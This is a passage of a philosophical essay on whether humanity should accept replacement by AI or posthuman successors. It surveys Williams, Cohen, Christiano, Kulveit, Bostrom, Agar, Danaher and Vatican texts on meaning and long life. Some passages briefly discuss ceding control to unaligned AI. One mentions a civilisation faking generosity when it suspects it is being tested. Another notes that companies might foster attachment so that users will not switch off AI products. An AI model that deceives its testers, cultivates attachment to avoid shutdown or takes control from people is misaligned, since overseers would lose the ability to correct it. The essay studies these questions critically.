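Many people would resist replacement even if the successors were conscious and nobody used force. Shiller regards this preference for humans as a bias, like favouring one's own race or sex. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, accused Musk of "speciesism" in 2015 for putting people ahead of digital minds.

Bernard Williams had answered this charge in his essay *The Human Prejudice*, published in 2006. He agreed that humans have no special importance to the universe, but only because the universe has no point of view and so nothing is important to it. When Sutton asks people to step aside from being human and take the universe's point of view, Williams would reply that there is none to take. People value things as humans, and he saw no mistake in their giving humans a special place. He imagined wise and fair-minded aliens who decided it would be best to remove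 humanity. Williams thought it right to ask "Which side are you on?" of any human who felt obliged by the aliens' reasoning to help them.

A racist could ask the same question, and loyalty to a group does not excuse mistreating outsiders. But racism wrongs people who exist and have claims of their own. A mind that was never built has no complaint about that, just as the children a couple never had have none. People can therefore decline to build their replacements without wronging anyone.

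The charge of prejudice becomes serious once conscious AIs exist. Ignoring their suffering because they are made of silicon would be prejudice in the ordinary sense. Treating them fairly might require humans to give up a good deal, including land, power and a monopoly on political rights, but it would not require them to die out, which no one asks of one human group for the sake of another.

Williams's argument also depends on who "we" are. Drawing on him, Finneron-Burns includes human bodies in her definition of humanity because people feel kinship with their own kind and care that their own kind goes on thinking and making art. But a child raised partly by AIs might feel closer to them than to strangers on another continent. Kinship could spread to machines, as Sutton would like. A company could also cultivate it on purpose, because customers are unlikely to switch off a product they love.

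### Keeping what already exists

In *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011), the philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that people have reason to keep a valuable thing even when they could replace it with something somewhat better. People who value a particular thing, and not only the amount of value it contains, do not exchange it as soon as a better one comes along. A mother may wish that her son were kinder and healthier without wanting to swap him for a kinder and healthier boy.

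Cohen accepted that other considerations can outweigh this reason, so it does not require people to preserve humanity in all circumstances, but it makes replacement harder to justify. Under Shiller's principle, sufficiently better lives are enough to justify replacing human ones, whereas Cohen would also count the loss of the people and ways of life being replaced.

Scheffler, quoted by Torres, likewise sees something close to "a conceptual connection between valuing something and wanting it to be sustained". If humanity vanished, its songs, friendships, family celebrations and jokes would vanish too. AIs might have their own songs and jokes, but these would be little consolation, just as the last speakers of a language are not consoled that another is thriving. AIs that kept human practices going would preserve more of what Scheffler describes, so his argument counts most heavily against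 successors that inherit little from people.

Frick applies a similar idea to humanity as a whole. According to Finneron-Burns, he thinks humanity is valuable for its own sake because of its unique capacities for language, reasoning, morality and art, and its sense of history. He argues that cherishing something gives people reason to preserve it without giving them reason to make more of it. He uses this to explain why it would be better for the same trillions of people to live over a long period than all at once before dying out. If the only reason to avoid extinction were to create more happy people, the two would be equally good.

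Finneron-Burns objects that humans, unlike the Great Sphinx of Giza, die. If people could respect the value of humans without creating new ones, they could respect it and still let humanity end. Her own comparison with a forest suggests a reply for Frick. Someone who values a forest need not plant other forests but must replace the trees that die. On this reading, humanity has to last even though each human dies.

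Frick's argument gives people good reason to reject extinction, but it does less to protect humanity's place in the world. He wants humanity to survive and flourish, and a few million flourishing people might be enough. Shiller is already willing to keep a token population. Keeping so few people would ignore the claims of the billions alive today, but once they had lived out their lives, Frick's argument would not require anyone to maintain a population of billions. Hendrycks's argument against replacement has a different weakness, because sufficiently happy newcomers could outweigh everything of value in a human community.

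### When an unaligned AI would be a good successor

In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano asked when people should be content to hand the future to an AI that was not aligned with them. He calls an AI aligned if it is trying to do what its operators want. A good successor does not have to be trying to do that, but the world would go well if it got what it wanted.

*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* quotes Christiano's observation that many people feel "we should be happy for our AI descendants, whatever they choose to do". He does not share the feeling, which he thinks comes from comparing AIs to children, when comparing them to corporations would be just as accurate. An automated soft-drinks company that spread through the universe in pursuit of profit would also be a descendant of humanity.

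To show what a good unaligned successor might be like, Christiano imagines programmers simulating the Earth and letting evolution run until a civilisation slightly less mature than ours appears. The programmers show it the real world and hand over control. Because it runs perhaps a thousand times faster than people, it soon overtakes them. Nobody designed its values, but its members might have friendships, arguments and art.

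Christiano would first test whether the simulated civilisation was the kind that would hand over control to others in the same position. The test follows from a version of the golden rule. Civilisations that face extinction would all do better if they were willing to trust one another with the future, but only if they limited that trust to civilisations that would do the same. The test would be hard to carry out because a civilisation that suspected it was in a simulation might pretend to be generous, and because people could predict its choice only by predicting what it would conclude about other civilisations.

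Christiano puts more weight on an AI's preferences than on its experiences, because the preferences of whoever is in charge will shape almost everything that happens afterwards. An AI that wanted only paperclips would be a poor successor even if it enjoyed making them. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* suggests that the paperclip-maker is a stereotype, and that people judge unaligned AIs harshly because they picture them with alien or random preferences. An AI trained on human writing would probably be less alien, but it could be familiar with human values without holding them.

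Alignment does not guarantee a good successor. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, doubt that AIs should share human preferences, and point out that some humans are sociopaths and sadists. An AI perfectly aligned with a sadist would be worse than a decent one that ignored its operators. Even so, an AI aligned with reasonable people has an advantage over any good successor, because those people could still use it to investigate possible successors and hand over control later. If they gave control to a successor they had misjudged, they could not reverse the decision.

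### Why the idea of succession spreads

Kulveit, in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, explains why people might adopt these ideas whether or not they are true. Most people who build advanced AI know the arguments that it could end in disaster, and they also want to think well of themselves. Even without a disaster, it is sad to expect machines to surpass everything people are proud of. Believing that AI is humanity's child, that succession is the next stage of evolution and that the builders are its heroes makes all this easier to bear. Some people seem to have accepted the idea. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, quoted in Truthdig, told a reporter that many AI researchers in Palo Alto think it would be good to wipe people out.

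The origin of a belief does not show that it is false. Kulveit thinks succession ideas are false and dangerous, but he sets the question of their truth aside for most of the essay and keeps his counter-arguments for an appendix. A similar explanation would fit the opposite belief, since it is comforting to think that one's own species is irreplaceable. If Kulveit is right that AI researchers would find succession attractive even if the arguments for it were bad, the fact that many of them believe in it is weak evidence for it. His account does not affect Shiller's premises, which anyone can examine without asking who finds them comforting.

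Kulveit argues more directly in his appendix that advocates of succession often defend the modest claim that some kind of succession might one day be desirable, then treat it as support for the much bolder claim that the succession likely to happen by default would be good. People are still far from the limits of how wise they could become, individually or together. If a wiser humanity chose to hand over control after long reflection, that would be very different from losing control in a race between companies, even if the same machines took over.

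## What could make a posthuman future worth having

Before a wiser humanity changed itself or handed over control, it would want to know what sort of life it was choosing. People tend to ask at once whether a posthuman life would be good for whoever lived it, whether it would be good for someone alive now to become such a being, and whether the life would mean anything. A yes to the first question doesn't imply a yes to the second, since a cat may have a good life even if it wouldn't be good for anybody to become a cat. The third question is also separate, because a life could be long, healthy and delightful and still have no point.

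### Better health, thought and feeling

The best-known defence of becoming posthuman is Bostrom's *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (2008). He calls a being posthuman if it has at least one central capacity far beyond anything a human can now reach without new technology. These capacities are health (staying healthy and active), cognition (including understanding humour and music), and emotion (enjoying life and responding fittingly to other people). The definition is broad enough to include a woman who is still fit at 300 but otherwise ordinary, though most people who knew her would probably still consider her human.

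Bostrom claims only that some posthuman lives would be very good. He accepts that others would be wretched, and he sets aside cost, danger and the effects on society. His case starts from what people already want. In one survey he cites, 27 per cent of respondents said they would like to live to 100 or beyond, yet 64 per cent said it would be worth living that long even if they had to exercise, watch their diet and avoid alcohol, tobacco and stress. Bostrom suspects that people try to sound wise about death when they answer the first question, and that their answers to the second, more practical one are closer to what they really want. Old people, who know most about old age, usually want to go on living. In a study of 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98, about 41 per cent would not have traded any of their remaining time for a shorter life in excellent health.

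Bostrom bases his case for greater mental ability on how much gifted people value further improvement. A hundred dollars matters less to a millionaire than to a pauper, but talented musicians seem at least as keen to improve as untalented ones. If every gain in musical ability is worth having up to the level of the best living musician, it would be a strange coincidence if the next gain were worth nothing. He admits that his evidence is anecdotal, and that some people may have become good because they already cared more. Emotion is harder to argue about, since nobody can describe a feeling that no human brain can produce. Bostrom compares today's adults to children who can't see why grown-ups care so much about romantic love.

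He also argues more generally that posthumans could live a far wider range of lives than people can. Just as a tribe that has always lived in one narrow valley can reasonably suppose that the land beyond it holds something valuable, we have fair reason to expect that some of these lives would be very good. But a wider range also includes more bad lives, and the argument doesn't indicate how many of the first posthumans would end up living them.

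Bostrom argues that becoming posthuman could be good for people alive now, since a person could add new capacities slowly and by choice, keeping her memories, many of her desires and many of her friends. He contrasts this with the case of Joe Bloggs, who might agree that the composer Joseph Haydn had the better life and still lose by turning into Haydn, because he would have to give up all his memories, aims and character. Bostrom thinks growing up is a better comparison. Adults have lost some of what they had as infants, including the ability to learn a language without an accent, but nobody thinks growing up is bad for children. If people ordinarily matured into posthumans, he argues, failing to do so would look like a misfortune. He allows for exceptions, such as a man whose deepest commitment is to a wife who wants him to stay as he is.

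The comparison with growing up makes his case look stronger than it is. A three-year-old has few settled attachments to lose, and she is surrounded by adults who have already grown up and know what she will need. A forty-year-old man who becomes posthuman already has a marriage, a trade and settled interests, and nobody has made the change before him.

### What an enhanced person might leave behind

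The New Zealand philosopher Nicholas Agar thinks such attachments are a reason to refuse radical enhancement. In *Humanity's End* (2010), he argued that a way of living can be valuable for members of one species but not another, so people who enhanced themselves radically would risk losing touch with what makes their lives good. In *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), he distinguished between what an ability achieves and what exercising it is worth to the person who has it. Bionic legs would be better than ordinary ones for delivering a letter across a city, where faster is always better. But legs that made a marathon effortless would take away much of what the runner loved about it, and spectators could no longer imagine themselves in her place. Agar accepts modest enhancement, but thinks that past some point further gains are worth less to people because those gains distance them from what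 they value.

Bostrom's story of someone becoming posthuman supports Agar more than Bostrom intends. Early on, the hero stops spending weekends in the pub with old friends who talk about football, and finds new friends to discuss things that now seem more significant. Bostrom writes that life improves at this stage "by any reasonable criteria", but the old friends might disagree. He answers the worry that human culture would come to seem trivial by saying that someone who has learnt to appreciate Schoenberg can still delight in a folk song. He is right about songs, but a friendship needs two people who can surprise each other. Someone who thought a thousand times faster than her friend might only be able to love him the way people love small children.

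A posthuman life could still be a good one, and Agar's objection has less force if friends change together at about the same pace. The objection also applies to changes that most people approve of. A shepherd's son who goes to university may end up with little to say to his father, yet few people conclude that he should have stayed at home. But he could talk to graduates before he went, and he can come back for the summer. Agar's argument is strongest against changes that people would make alone and could not reverse.

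### Meaning when nothing needs doing

According to the philosopher Susan Wolf, a life gets its meaning from active engagement with things worth engaging with. In Greek myth, the gods condemn Sisyphus to roll a stone up a hill forever. Wolf thinks a drug that made him love the work would make him happy but wouldn't make his life meaningful, because the work still wouldn't be worthwhile. A doctor who saved lives but felt only boredom would also be missing something, despite doing worthwhile work. Someone who spends every evening in front of the television isn't actively engaged, however contented they may be.

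Plenty of worthwhile things would still exist after superintelligence, but people might have nothing to contribute to them. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom supposes that people build superintelligence safely and use it well. They then live in what he calls a "post-instrumental" condition, in which human effort serves no practical purpose and people can reshape human nature itself. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* contrasts this with most earlier utopias, where sickness and scarcity remain but society deals with them better.

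Bostrom calls the loss of jobs shallow redundancy, and his answer is a culture of leisure that would teach people to enjoy art, sport, nature, food and conversation. Deep redundancy would also remove the need for effort outside work. As Hammerton explains in his review *Deep Utopia* (2024), nobody would need to exercise if tiny machines could condition the body overnight, or to study if an AI could write new skills straight into the brain. Chace, another reviewer, finds the premise implausible because every challenge people have met so far has revealed several new ones. New challenges may keep appearing, but machines would presumably be better at those too.

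Bostrom's answer to deep redundancy is partly that life in a solved world could be rich enough in pleasure and beauty to make up for a shortage of meaning. Hammerton objects that this requires an account of how to weigh these goods against each other, which Bostrom's book does not give. Bostrom also doubts that meaning would have to be scarce. According to Hammerton's summary of the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory, a fully meaningful life has to produce value in the world, which people in a solved world could not do. Bostrom asks why it wouldn't be enough to love and appreciate what is good. People with nothing else to do would have more opportunity for that than anyone has now.

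On Wolf's account, appreciation may be enough for a meaningful life, as long as it is active. A man who has spent thirty years getting to know Bach's cantatas is engaged with something of worth, although he has added nothing to them. If he instead lets an AI install the knowledge, he skips that engagement, and afterwards he may be closer to a passive television viewer than he appears.

Some things also can't be left to a machine, however capable, because it matters who does them. A son who sends a machine to apologise to his mother has not apologised. Bostrom counts such purposes among those that would survive, since one person can want something from another person in particular. These purposes could fill a good part of a life and don't require scarcity, but they depend on people continuing to want one another. For example, if the mother came to prefer the machine's company, she might not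 much mind whether her son apologised himself.

### The case for games

People who face no necessary obstacles can still create some for themselves by playing games. The philosopher Bernard Suits, in *The Grasshopper* (1978), defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer wants the ball in the hole but accepts rules against carrying it there, because without them there would be no golf. Suits thought people would be left with games in a utopia where machines supplied everything else. Bostrom calls goals of this kind "artificial purpose" and adds that an AI could design the challenges.

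Thomas Hurka argued in *Games and the Good* (2006) that a game can be worth playing even if its goal has no value, because achieving something difficult is good in itself. It is good partly because it takes skill and planning in which many steps have to fit together. Going round a golf course in 68 strokes is an achievement, even though it doesn't matter to anyone where the ball ends up.

An achievement still counts even if a machine could do better. Chess is as popular as ever, long after programs overtook its best players. A game has to be difficult for the person playing it, so posthumans would need harder games. People also don't need high stakes to care, and Kirkus Reviews highlights Bostrom's observation that more people cheer a soccer goal than cheer the eradication of a disease.

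If people could edit their minds at will, a golfer could install the skill or delete the wish to win. Unlike golfers today, he would need some way to stop himself from doing either.

Suits was less sure about this than the people who quote him. Near the end of his book, one man in utopia builds houses that nobody needs. Another works on scientific problems whose answers are already in the computers, but refuses to look them up, as one might with a crossword. Suits's Grasshopper fears that if such people realised they were only playing games, they would decide that their lives were not worth living.

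Whether they would be right depends on what else they had. Curing cancer would be worth more than an equally hard round of golf, because the cure would be valuable too. Nobody could achieve that in a utopia without diseases. But most people alive today have never cured anything, and they don't usually find their lives pointless because of it.

### Cyborgs or players

Danaher's *Automation and Utopia* (2019) builds a social ideal partly on games. Danaher argues that people are becoming obsolete, by which he means that their activity matters less and less, not that they will die out (Futures Podcast, *Cyborg or Virtual Utopia?*). He thinks work is bad for most people most of the time and welcomes its end, but he worries about the automation of everything else. He expects machines to block human achievement, monopolise attention, manipulate people and make the world harder to understand. People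 would become what he calls moral patients, who receive well-being but change nothing.

Danaher considers two ways out. In a cyborg utopia, people fuse themselves with machines to stay relevant in the real world. In a virtual utopia, they leave real-world work to machines and find purpose in games and virtual worlds. The first corresponds closely to merging with machines and the second to living beside them, although people in the virtual utopia have none of the work that Licklider's human partners still shared equally with machines.

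Danaher sees much to like in the cyborg utopia, including new kinds of science and art, but he prefers the virtual one. According to the Dublin Review of Books, he thinks becoming cyborgs would make people too dependent on technology and still condemn them to a life of work. Vector's *Automation and Utopia* adds that he expects this change to make a universal basic income less likely and to prolong the injustices of capitalism. People might have to keep upgrading themselves indefinitely to stay employable.

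The point about work is a good one. It would also be doubtful whether the cyborgs' achievements were their own if their artificial parts did more than 99.9 per cent of the thinking, as Kurzweil's forecast implies. But the point about dependence is at least as strong an objection to Danaher's own choice, the virtual utopia. People living in virtual worlds would need machines for their food, their safety and the worlds themselves, and would have given up any part in running them. They would have nothing to bargain with, which is the position Kulveit and colleagues warn about. They could act heroically in the game, but outside it they would be only moral patients. The virtual utopia could be a good life, but only if somebody or something else had already secured people's safety.

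Nobody has to choose between these futures for everyone at once. Forethought points out that almost no one has proposed a positive vision of what should come after superintelligence. It suggests aiming first for "viatopia", a stage from which society would be well placed to reach something close to the best possible future, even if nobody yet knows what that would be. This is a sensible aim for anyone unsure whether Bostrom, Agar or Danaher is right, and it gives people a reason to begin with changes they can undo. For example, someone could try a game for a year and tell others what it was like before considering uploading, which may be irreversible.

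### Would a very long life become tedious?

Many visions of a posthuman future promise enormously long lives. In *The Makropulos Case* (1973), Bernard Williams argued that nobody should want to live forever. His example was Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek, who drank an elixir of life and has been 42 for three hundred years. She no longer finds joy in anything, and in the end she refuses another dose and dies.

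Williams thought her boredom was no accident. He argued that people have a reason to go on living because they have desires that aren't conditional on being alive, such as wanting to finish a book or see a child grow up. If Elina's character stays the same, eventually everything that could happen to a woman of that character will have happened. If her character changes enough to make the world fresh again, the new life may have little to do with anything she now wants to live for. Vinge described much the same dilemma when he feared that a very old mind would either repeat itself like a tape loop or outgrow the person it started as.

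The philosopher John Martin Fischer replied in 1994 that some pleasures run out but others can be enjoyed repeatedly. Someone who climbs a mountain to prove she can has no reason to do it again. Good meals, music, sex and prayer stay rewarding if people space them sensibly. A woman who heard her favourite symphony every five years would hear it 200 times in a thousand years, as often as some music lovers hear theirs in an ordinary lifetime. Fischer also pointed out that people's characters change in normal lives, and that a twenty-year-old can still care about what she will want at sixty.

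Walter Glannon argued that living beyond about 200 years would be undesirable, because memories and plans could not link a person to a self that distant in time. Bostrom replies that he can easily think of projects that would take him centuries and that enhancement could improve memory. He adds that, by Glannon's standard, it would be undesirable for a small child to grow up, since adults don't remember being small and small children don't make plans for decades ahead.

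Bostrom also treats a long healthspan as an option, which a person could stop using at any age. This is the best answer to Williams, because his argument concerns living for ever and even his heroine was able to end her life. But it does not apply to an upload whose owner will not let it stop.

Moravec's more drastic remedy was to rewrite the upload's capacity for boredom. Williams would have thought this a mistake, because he regarded boredom as something close to perception, a way of noticing that one's relation to the world has become poor. A mind that could never be bored might spend ten thousand years on something worthless and be no better off than Sisyphus on Wolf's drug. It would be safer to leave the capacity for boredom intact and give the mind more to be interested in.

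### The religious objection

Two Vatican documents from 2026 reject the idea of surpassing humanity. The International Theological Commission's *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* describes transhumanism as the belief that people should use technology to overcome their biological limits, particularly ageing and even death. It describes posthumanism, in the strict sense, as doubting that any human form deserves to be preserved. The Commission suspects that such dreams come from resentment of life as it is. It fears a split between an enhanced humanity and a primitive one "ultimately doomed for extinction", and asks who would have the power to decide. It sees a person's identity as both a gift and a task, because people shape themselves but start from a body they did not choose.

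Two months later, Leo XIV (2026) argued in *Magnifica Humanitas*, his encyclical on AI, that humanity flourishes "not despite limitations, but often through them". He writes that illness, failure and loss make room for compassion and generosity, and that eliminating suffering entirely would also mean extinguishing love and desire. He welcomes technology that relieves suffering, but fears that once people see human beings as something to perfect or surpass, they will more easily accept that some lives are worth less, and will justify "necessary sacrifices" at the expense of the weakest.

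Bostrom argued in 2008 that a posthuman could still be vulnerable, dependent and limited, and that it might not need misfortune to grow morally. He thought such a being would still face plenty of misfortune, since if it lived for a thousand years it could lose a friend it had known for nine hundred. He also pointed out that many religious people already expect a radical transformation after death and think it will be very good for them.

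Leo XIV would accept that last point, because he believes that people are called to become more than human. He thinks they do so through God's grace, received in love, and not by making themselves self-sufficient. He and Bostrom disagree less about whether a person could gain from a radical transformation than about where it has to come from. Arguments about health or intelligence are unlikely to settle that disagreement, because whether someone accepts the Pope's answer depends largely on whether they share his faith.

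Other parts of the objection don't depend on faith. The argument from limits supports keeping some limits, but not necessarily the present ones. Few people think anaesthetics or the end of smallpox made human love shallower. Neither document says where relieving suffering stops and escaping the human condition begins. The Commission asks how far enhancement may go, but answers only that people must balance what is technically possible against what is "humanly sensible".

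The warning about lives that count for less is harder to dismiss. Bostrom assumes that people and posthumans would have the same moral status. This is reasonable because his subject is how well a life goes for whoever lives it, but actual posthumans might not share the assumption.

### Pleasant lives and meaningful ones

Imagine two posthumans who enjoy themselves equally. One lives in a private paradise where an AI anticipates every wish and provides a new pleasure before the last one fades. The other has spent eighty years learning an instrument that takes a century to master. She plays it with friends, who tell her when she plays badly, and she is helping to raise a child who doesn't always listen to her.

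The two lives are equally pleasant, but the second has value beyond pleasure. The woman is doing something she can fail at, and other people would notice if she stopped. The man in the first life would not notice if the whole world outside his paradise disappeared. Meeting in a virtual world would not spoil the second life as long as the friends and the child were real, so Danaher's utopia could contain either kind of life. An AI would spoil the second life if it had arranged for her to love the instrument because that kept her busy.

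A conscious successor with no human past could also have the second kind of life. It could have the capacities Bostrom describes, play games that were hard for it, and love things worthy of love. Wolf's definition does not require any particular ancestry. Agar's argument would not count against such a successor, because it would have no human attachments to lose. Leo XIV, who treats a machine's care as an imitation, would presumably deny that such a successor could love anything.

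A future in which new minds replaced us and did not take up our projects would lack the meaning that comes from carrying on what particular people began. A woman who finishes her grandmother's dictionary of a dying language has a reason to do it that an equally able stranger does not have. The new minds would form ties like this among themselves within a few generations, as settlers do in a new country, so their civilisation need not mean any less to them than ours does to us. But human projects like the dictionary would remain unfinished. People who care about such projects therefore have a reason, beyond wanting a future full of meaningful lives, to want human descendants or at least successors who will continue what humans started.
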